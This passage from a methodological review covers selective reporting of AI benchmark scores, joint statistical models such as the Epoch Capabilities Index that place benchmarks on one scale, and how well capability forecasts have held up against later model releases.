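For the largest models, most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. So a reviewer looking for slopes from many model families on the same test will often find only a few. The study covered only press releases and blog posts, so some of the missing scores may appear in technical documents.

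A missing benchmark score doesn't always mean the model did badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks in the February 2026 releases of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for the newer GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It notes that several models had already passed 90%, so the test no longer separated the best ones, though cost or marketing could also explain an omission. Dropping a test once scores have levelled off still biases a slope fitted to raw accuracy, because it removes the flat top of the curve.

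The evidence of selection is stronger on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard let some developers test many versions and publish only the score they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above the average by chance. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

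Published scores seem fairly accurate in at least one case. Epoch AI ran the GPQA Diamond science test on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the published scores. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but each of Epoch's scores had a standard error of two to three points, so a single comparison could easily miss a small exaggeration. Excluding Mistral's model, whose published score came from an outside evaluator, the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.1. That rules out large exaggeration on this test, but the comparison doesn't cover scores that developers didn't publish.

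### How much the Rosetta Stone test could detect

An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for both selective reporting and training aimed at particular benchmarks. The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had published a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten that no developer had reported, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. Then they estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group.

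Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and recalculated it. They repeated the test with each benchmark as the reference point for the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

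With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could detect only a large effect. The paper gives no standard error, but a difference of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true inflation would have had to be roughly 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The result is therefore good evidence against inflation worth a year or more, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter when comparing two rival models.

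The method also can't detect inflation that affects all models equally. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so if every developer gained the same amount by preparing for a benchmark, the benchmark would look easier. When outside evaluators fill in scores that a developer left out, the omission no longer affects the data, so the result is better evidence about targeted training than about selective reporting. The result also concerns the level of capability, so it doesn't show whether slopes are too steep.

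### A review with only directions of effect

Some reviews have no effect sizes to put in a funnel plot. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that decide which part of a network, which model or which agent should handle an input. Because the studies used different benchmarks, metrics and baselines, the team recorded only whether each one reported an improvement in quality, computing cost or speed. They looked for reporting bias in two other ways.

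One check for selective reporting was to see which outcomes each study reported. About 72% of studies gave a direction for both quality and efficiency, 22% for quality only and 2% for efficiency only. The quality-only share reached 40% for methods that blend the outputs of several components. Studies of these methods are also among the most likely to report better quality and the least likely to report better efficiency. How efficient these methods appear may therefore depend partly on which studies measured efficiency.

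The other check compared preprints with papers in named journals or conferences. Quality improved in 78.8% of the published papers that reported on it and in 73.5% of the preprints, an odds ratio of 1.33 after adjustment (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). Computing cost and speed showed no such difference. This is consistent with reviewers and editors preferring results that show better quality, but journals may also accept better methods. Neither check can find studies that nobody wrote up.

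Both checks would work for scaling papers. A reviewer could record which papers show every benchmark the team ran, and whether conference papers report clean trends more often than preprints do. This would still be vote counting, with its usual weaknesses, but it wouldn't require standard errors.

### Registration, full release and fixed panels

Scaling research is well suited to registration because its main claims are predictions. Before training its largest model, a team could register the equation, the benchmarks and their formats, the metric, the number of seeds and a prediction interval for each score. This would prevent the team from choosing a benchmark or curve to suit the result. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences accept registered reports, which would guarantee publication even if the prediction failed. Companies may refuse to reveal their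 plans in full. For tests of chemical and biological risk, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and give sensitive details to an independent third party.

Full release means publishing every result, including those from failed seeds, diverged runs and benchmarks on which the models scored no better than chance. Reviewers could then estimate success rates and thresholds without guessing what was missing. Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for Chatbot Arena that would make every submitted score permanent and public and limit private variants to perhaps three at a time. Even if a company kept its largest models private, releasing the scores and training compute of every version tested would help.

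A fixed panel is a set of benchmarks that every developer runs on every model, whatever the scores. The panel should keep easy tests until a date set in advance, so that nobody can drop them when a curve flattens. Costs vary widely. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 short tests on models from seven developers every day for less than $50, and cites a cost of $40,000 for one run of a demanding set of agent benchmarks on nine models.

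The main weakness of a fixed panel is that developers will train for it. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose running AI tests like supervised exams, with secret questions and a fixed share of them replaced in every round. Measuring slopes would also require each round to keep enough questions from the previous round to link the two. Otherwise, an easier set of questions would look like progress.

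## Joint models that place many benchmarks on one scale

A joint model is a single statistical model fitted to all the benchmark scores at once. It estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare AI models that took different tests, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different papers. This is useful because most existing scores don't come from a fixed panel of tests given to every AI model. Averaging published slopes doesn't solve this problem, because a logit slope on one benchmark isn't comparable with a logit slope on another.

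### Capabilities between compute and scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to build scaling laws from nearly 100 models that other people had already trained. Most open model families contain only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable curve. Plotting all the families together doesn't work either, because some get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore placed a few capabilities between compute and scores:

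S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

logit(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is the set of capabilities of model m, and C_m is its training compute. For model family f, ν_f sets the starting level of each capability and θ_f sets how fast it grows with compute. E_m is the error rate of model m on a task. The constants α and β depend on the task but not on the family, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Two models with the same capabilities should get the same score, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

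With only one capability, a family's logit slope on a task is θ_f multiplied by β. A family that improves twice as fast as another on a mathematics test should then improve twice as fast on every other test. The crossed random-effects model doesn't require this, because it gives each pairing of family and benchmark its own deviation. Adding more capabilities to Ruan's equations relaxes the constraint.

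Ruan and colleagues identified the capabilities using the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

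These figures are weaker evidence for a general ability than they seem. The models vary widely in size, and any two benchmarks that improve with size will be correlated across such a set, even if they test unrelated skills. The straight lines also aren't surprising when a family has so few models. Three points with no real relationship would give an R² above 0.9 about a fifth of the time.

The predictions are a better test. Ruan and colleagues report predicting several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the agent prediction used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, which no one could measure until OpenAI had trained it. Forecasting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet also requires the first equation, which depends on an estimate of how efficiently the model's family uses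 compute.

### Separate skills and family starting levels

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, from December 2025, handles differences between families in the same way as a random-effects model. It gives each AI model several latent abilities:

abilities = u_f + B·x

The family's starting levels, u_f, come from a normal distribution shared by all families. The features x are the logarithms of the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, plus the product of the two, and B holds their effects. A logistic curve with a floor at the guessing rate turns the abilities into an expected score on each benchmark. All families share the slopes in B, so the framework allows less variation than Ruan's in how fast families improve. The paper names family-specific slopes as a direction for future work.

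The data cover 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 285 models from 170 families. Four abilities were enough to describe the scores. To give each ability a clear meaning, the researchers tied it to one benchmark: MATH Level 5 for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning.

Mathematical ability depended more on training tokens (a coefficient of 0.77) than on parameters (0.43), while common sense depended more on parameters (0.84) than on tokens (0.38). This difference could explain some conflicts between studies. If one team mainly increases model size and another mainly increases training data, they may disagree about which tasks benefit from scale, though both may be right about their own models.

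The paper also compared several ways of predicting the scores of about ten models left out of the fit.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training compute only | 14.2 |
| Parameters, tokens and their product | 11.0 |
| Four latent abilities | 7.1 |
| Compute plus a starting level for each family | 4.8 |

Using latent abilities halved the error of the compute-only method, but adding a starting level for each model family to that method reduced it further. So most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from knowing the family. The latent model predicted MATH Level 5 better, with an error of 3.4 points against 8.2. It also produces prediction intervals, and nearly all of them contained the actual score. Most of the width of these intervals came from the scatter of individual scores, so adding more models to the data would not narrow them much.

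The number of families is also misleading. The paper counts each fine-tuned version as a separate family, so the average family has fewer than two models. Dozens of these families are fine-tunes of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, yet the statistical model treats their starting levels as independent, which is pseudo-replication.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out compute altogether and gives each AI model a single capability. Its equation is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

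score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark slope α_b sets how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. It differs from a scaling slope because the equation doesn't contain compute. The equation comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. The usual version uses individual answers, whereas this one uses each model's overall score on a benchmark.

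The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of possible pairings. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the 253 free parameters by least squares, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The original fit therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition, and 1% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 scored 87% and 25% on the same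 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current, Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, reported with a 90% credible interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. For the remaining models, the interval shows how uncertain their position is relative to the anchors.

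The Bayesian version assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is:

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b, the benchmark's noise level, is the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. This noise includes sampling error and everything else that moves a score away from the curve, such as a model's particular strengths and differences in how people ran the test.

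The priors on slope and noise are hierarchical, so the estimates are partially pooled across benchmarks. A new benchmark with only a few scores gets a slope and noise level close to the typical ones. Capability and difficulty have wide, flat priors that don't favor newer models or models with more compute.

### The meaning of a benchmark slope

Epoch AI illustrates the benchmark slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. The first two rows below give the formula's results for weaker models, and the rest are Epoch AI's own figures.

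| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores might therefore call the ability emergent, while the same models' WeirdML scores would show steady progress.

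A shared scale helps reviewers compare slopes from different benchmarks. As the ECI rises from 140 to 150, the logit of the expected score rises by 0.8 on WeirdML and by 2.1 on ARC-AGI. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat this difference as heterogeneity, but dividing each rise by the benchmark's slope gives ten ECI points in both cases. A reviewer can therefore convert logit slopes from different benchmarks into capability gained per tenfold increase in compute, provided the benchmark slopes are well estimated.

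The slope and difficulty of a new benchmark are often hard to estimate. If every model scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve relating capability to score, and many combinations of slope and difficulty fit almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

### Scaling slopes on the common scale

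Once models have capability estimates, a reviewer can compare how fast different families improve with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this comparison for a few families as a step towards estimating algorithmic progress. It uses the original scale rather than ECI points. The last column converts its published slopes, which use natural logarithms.

| Family | Published slope | Capability gained per tenfold compute |
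|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The standard deviation of these slopes is about 22% of their mean. That is less than half the relative variation in INCLUDE-2.0 and less than a quarter of that on the leaderboard Hardy and colleagues studied. The variation may be smaller partly because the common scale removes differences between benchmarks. But the table covers only four families from two developers, with about four models per family, which is too little data to establish how much families vary in general. The researchers couldn't explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 was so low.

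A single line fitted through all models with known compute had a slope of 0.22, about a third steeper than the average slope within families. The gap resembles the one Kirkley found between cities, because newer AI models tend to have better training methods as well as more compute. A joint scale makes the models comparable, but a reviewer still has to compare models within families to estimate the effect of compute.

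### The parallel with network meta-analysis

Medical researchers face a similar problem when no trial has compared two drugs directly. If some trials compare drug A with drug B, and others compare B with C, network meta-analysis estimates the difference between A and C by adding the A–B and B–C differences. For benchmarks, the AI models correspond to drugs and the benchmarks to trials. If models A and B have both been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B links A to C.

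In an invented example, A scores 60% on WeirdML and B scores 50%. Dividing the difference in logits, 0.405, by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 puts A about 5.1 ECI points above B. On ARC-AGI, B scores 50% and C scores 30%, which puts B about 4.0 points above C. A should then be about 9.1 points above C. If the two differences have standard errors of 2 and 1.5 points, the standard error of the total is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. Each extra link adds uncertainty, so a comparison through a long chain of models can be very imprecise.

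Both methods assume that the links are interchangeable, which medical statisticians call transitivity. In drug research, the assumption fails if the trials of A against B enrolled mostly young patients, the trials of B against C enrolled mostly old ones, and age changes how well the drugs work. With benchmarks, it fails if model B is better at one of the two tests than its general level would suggest, or if testers gave it more help on one of them. Combining benchmarks also requires assuming that the estimated slopes convert scores on different tests into the same units, which is usually unnecessary with drug trials.

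A reviewer can check the assumption wherever there is both direct and indirect evidence. Suppose A and C had also both taken a third test, which put A only 2 points ahead, with a standard error of 2. The two estimates would differ by 7.1 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2²), or 3.2. A gap of 2.2 standard errors would be a reason to doubt one of the links. The reviewer should also check that the linking models took each test under similar conditions, just as medical reviewers check that the patients in different trials are similar.

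Another check is to hide some scores and see how well the joint model predicts them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this check to compare the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both had a typical error of about ten percentage points (root mean square). This supports the general approach but doesn't show that the logistic curve is the right one. Hiding scores at random is also a weak test of predictions across long time gaps. Most AI models have been tested on benchmarks from about their own time, so a typical hidden score is easier to predict than, say, a 2023 model's score on a 2026 test.

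Some benchmarks that are far apart in difficulty are only weakly linked. In Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks, no model has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but all five got at least 82% on GSM8K and no more than 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K was nearly too easy for them and the mock exam far too hard, so their scores are little help in estimating the distance between the two tests. The index also uses many other benchmarks that help to link old and new models, but anyone comparing models several years apart should still check which tests connect them.

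### Is one scale enough?

Models with the same index score can perform very differently on a particular test, even though the index predicts the same result for each of them. In the same data from Epoch AI, three models had an ECI of 138.6, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, o3-mini scored 64% and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%.

Some of these differences correlate with the laboratory that built the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

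The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to score high on it. It combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

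A second dimension of capability affects the index's credible intervals as well as its rankings. The index treats a model's scores as independent once its capability is known. If Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on every coding benchmark, five coding benchmarks provide much less evidence about general capability than five independent benchmarks would. The index can also shift when the mix of benchmarks changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any information.

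Including people makes the problem more obvious. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both rankings. A four-axis version of the index from September 2026 therefore gives four ability scores to each AI model and each of nine groups of people.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
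|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software engineering and remote work |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that are now largely saturated |

The model gives each benchmark a weight for each ability and adds the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single-axis model did, with a cross-validation score about 1,000 higher, give or take 33. Some of this gain probably comes from the human groups, which a single axis fits badly.

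However, the available scores cover only 6% of the possible pairings, an average of about six scores per test-taker, which is very little information for estimating four abilities. Different sets of axes could explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the fitting program settled on different ones. To get a consistent answer, the developers added two kinds of prior information. The first is a strict ordering of some human groups, for example that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a model series improves on the one before.

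With both priors, all ten runs found the same four axes, but four runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six. Those four also gave 18 small or old AI models different positions on the agentic axis. The two sets of results fitted the scores equally well, so the data don't show which is correct. Both placed the best AI models in the same positions. The joint model therefore provides better evidence that one axis is too few than it does about where people stand relative to AI.

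The tests that best define the fourth axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so newer models' positions on it come mainly from the priors. One of the priors builds in an expectation that each release improves on the last, so an upward trend in these estimates is not entirely independent evidence of progress.

### Disagreements that a joint model can hide

A joint model attributes every difference between scores to one of its parameters or to noise. This explains some kinds of disagreement but hides others.

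| Source of disagreement | What happens to it in the index |
|---|---|
| One benchmark is harder than another | The difficulty D_b accounts for it |
| Scores rise faster on one benchmark than on another | The slope α_b accounts for it |
| Two models took different tests | Shared models and benchmarks link them |
| Testers used different prompts, tools or reasoning budgets | It changes the capability estimate or counts as noise |
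| Some models or scores are missing | Nothing in the equation represents it |
| Performance falls as models improve | It counts as noise |

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 58% with its largest reasoning budget, while its FrontierMath score was 3% both times. Its ECI rose from 136.2 to 139.2, although the underlying model was the same. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions, but takes other scores from developers and benchmark creators, who use their own setups. When the original dataset contained several results for one model on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest, so a model that more people had tested, or tested in more ways, had more chances of a high score.

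Missing scores do not bias estimates of a model's capability if, given that capability, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Selective reporting breaks this condition. As a rough illustration, if benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 10 percentage points, one ECI point corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%, so the noise in a single score is equivalent to about four ECI points. A developer that published only the scores above what its model's capability predicts would raise the model's estimated ECI by about three points compared with publishing everything, and the credible interval would not reflect this bias.

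The rules for including models can also remove evidence. The current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a model's exact capability is hard to estimate from scores near the extremes. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it tends to exclude the small models that fail most of their tests, and a reviewer studying emergence needs those models. The four-axis model and the latent-variable framework include a guessing floor for each benchmark, which makes it easier to keep these models' results.

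Inverse scaling disappears most completely, because the priors in the current index allow only positive benchmark slopes, so a predicted score can never fall as capability rises. If scores on some benchmark fell from 60% to 40% as capability rose from 130 to 150, the best fit would be a nearly flat line at about 50% with a high noise level. The benchmark would look uninformative even though its scores clearly fell with capability. The fit would obscure U-shaped curves in the same way. A reviewer can look for both patterns by plotting each benchmark's prediction errors against capability, or by refitting the model with slopes that may be negative.

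## What pooled evidence supports in capability forecasts

A pooled slope or a capability index describes existing models. A forecast of a future model also has to allow for how much that model may differ from earlier ones. Published forecasts often leave this out, so their ranges are too narrow.

### A forecast from six families

The six invented model families had an average logit slope of 0.8 per tenfold increase in compute, and their true slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.42. Suppose a developer has a seventh family whose current model scores 50% on the same benchmark, and plans a model with ten times the compute. Assume for simplicity that nobody can guess the answers. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, so the new model's predicted logit is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69%.

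| 95% interval used | Slope | Accuracy after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect interval for the mean | 0.72 to 0.88 | 67% to 71% |
| Random-effects interval for the mean | 0.35 to 1.25 | 59% to 78% |
| Prediction interval | −0.46 to 2.06 | 39% to 89% |
| Prediction interval with unlimited families | −0.02 to 1.62 | 50% to 83% |

The developer needs the range in the third row. Allowing for sampling error on a 500-question test, at both the start and the end, widens it only slightly, to between 38% and 89%.

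More data of the same kind would help little, as the last row shows, because only a moderator can reduce the variation between families. In the earlier example, careful tuning appeared to explain 69% of that variation. If it does, and the developer tuned carefully, the forecast would rise to 76%, with an interval of 57% to 88%. But if the link with tuning is a coincidence, this narrower interval is wrong.

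The developer can also measure the new family directly. If the family's small models gave a slope of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.5, partial pooling would reduce the estimate to 1.05. That slope implies an accuracy of 74%, with a range of about 60% to 84%. The range is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the mean and the between-study variance as known.

### Beyond the observed range

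All these intervals depend on the new model being typical of the population and on its compute lying within the range already studied. If the six families cover 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations and the new model uses 10²⁴, the forecaster is interpolating, because the other families include results at that scale. None of them has results at 10²⁶ operations, so a forecast there depends on the assumption that the logit keeps rising in a straight line.

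The prediction interval doesn't cover errors in that assumption. In the earlier example of a bending curve, studies that covered four tenfold increases in compute gave a slope of 1.1, but the slope over the next tenfold increase was only 0.6. Starting from 50%, the pooled slope would predict 75%, but the correct answer was 65%. More studies over the same range would make the forecaster more confident in the wrong number. The best tests of extrapolation cover short distances. The Apple predictions missed by about two points on average, but they reached only 6.7 times the compute of the fitted runs.

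The population of models can also change. In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without this feature, whose index scores rose by about 6 points a year. For mid-December 2024, the 90% prediction interval for the next record by a non-reasoning model ran from 129 to 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out that week and scored 142.7. Epoch AI fitted the line with hindsight, using data up to February 2025, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why o1 scored above an interval meant for non-reasoning models.

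### Checking a published forecast

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 capability units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), based on models released up to November 2025. The paper extended this trend three years ahead but called the result a naive forecast, because AI-driven research or slower growth in compute could break the trend.

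The forecast can be compared with later models once its units are converted into index points. On the paper's scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The index fixes the same two models at 130 and 150, so one unit equals about 24 points and the trend is about 13 points a year. Extended from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the trend implies about 166 by early November 2026, or 170 at the upper end of the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. At 13 points a year, the best models would have reached that score about seven months later.

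The conversion is rough. Measured from GPT-5, most other models that appear on both scales imply about 20 to 24 points per unit, which would put the central forecast between 164 and 167. The full range, about 18 to 27 points, would put it between 162 and 169. The set of benchmarks has also changed, and the switch to Bayesian scoring moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new method also needs a rule for perfect scores, because a beta distribution can't easily handle exactly 100%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of rule affects the results. None of these issues obviously explains a gap of eight points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

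Missing the upper end of 170 also doesn't refute the trend, because the interval of 0.45 to 0.67 covers only uncertainty in the slope of the line. It leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line, just as the interval for a mean slope leaves out the variation between families.

Epoch AI's latest trend estimate, based on data up to 1 September 2026, includes a prediction interval. The trend line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 168 in mid-November. The researchers calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of record-setting models around each line. For a record set on 9 November, the 90% interval runs from about 164.4 to 173.9. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the very top of this range. If the trend had continued unchanged, a score this high would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance. Bogaart and colleagues note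 that it is just one data point.

### Testing forecasts on past data

A backtest makes a forecast from earlier results and compares it with more recent ones that were held back. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a backtest whose forecast starts in September 2024. A straight line fitted to the data up to then slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The researchers deliberately chose the worst possible date, just before the first reasoning models.

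The most systematic backtest is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of four measures of capability.

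That result is less useful to forecasters than it looks. The test on the index begins in June 2024, when nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models because none had come out. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that the data can't determine a precise growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months and very different ones for the next five years. The backtest also measured only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show how often a prediction interval would have contained the result.

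A small check of intervals is possible with the scores that Epoch AI published alongside its trend. Seven reasoning models set records between September 2024 and October 2025. A straight line through them rises by 12.7 points a year and gives these forecasts for later records:

| Model | Release | Forecast | 90% prediction interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 149.9 to 156.3 | 153.1 |
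| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 153.9 | 150.6 to 157.2 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.8 | 152.2 to 159.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 156.8 | 153.1 to 160.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 158.5 | 154.5 to 162.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 160.1 | 155.9 to 164.4 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 165.4 | 160.2 to 170.6 | 174 |

The scores stayed within the forecast intervals for eight months but fell outside them at thirteen. The six successes are not independent, because an error in the line affects all of them. The scores also drifted above the forecasts over time. The check uses scores as calculated in September 2026 (November for the last row). A stricter test would use the index as it stood in October 2025.

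The last row alone is not enough to conclude that progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations. When progress doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But when the speed didn't change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A reported acceleration is therefore a reason to look for other evidence.

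### ARC-AGI-3 and the limits of a single benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models at the time scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

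Nobody could have predicted this from the scores available in March. A score near zero gives almost no information about how far a model is from success, so it is compatible with almost any rate of improvement. Even a forecaster who expected scores to double every two months would have predicted no more than 16% by November. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle very quickly. Tests of the same subject also cover different ranges of difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

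A joint model is of limited help in forecasting scores on a new test. If the forecaster had known in March that the best index score would rise from 158.6 to 174, and had used the original ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the predicted logit would have risen by about 3.2, which takes a score of 1% to only 21%. The actual score was higher, so either ARC-AGI-3 separates models much more sharply than the original test, or models improved faster at this kind of puzzle than they did in general. A forecaster can estimate a new test's slope from the index only after some models have scored well above zero, which is too late for this forecast.

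GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, a bigger difference than many scaling studies find between model sizes. The answer to "When will a model first score 90%?" was November 2026 on the adapted setup, but neither of these two models had reached that score on the standard one. Forecasters have to specify the tools, prompts and reasoning budget in advance, or they can't tell afterwards whether they were right.

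### Forecasting when an ability will appear

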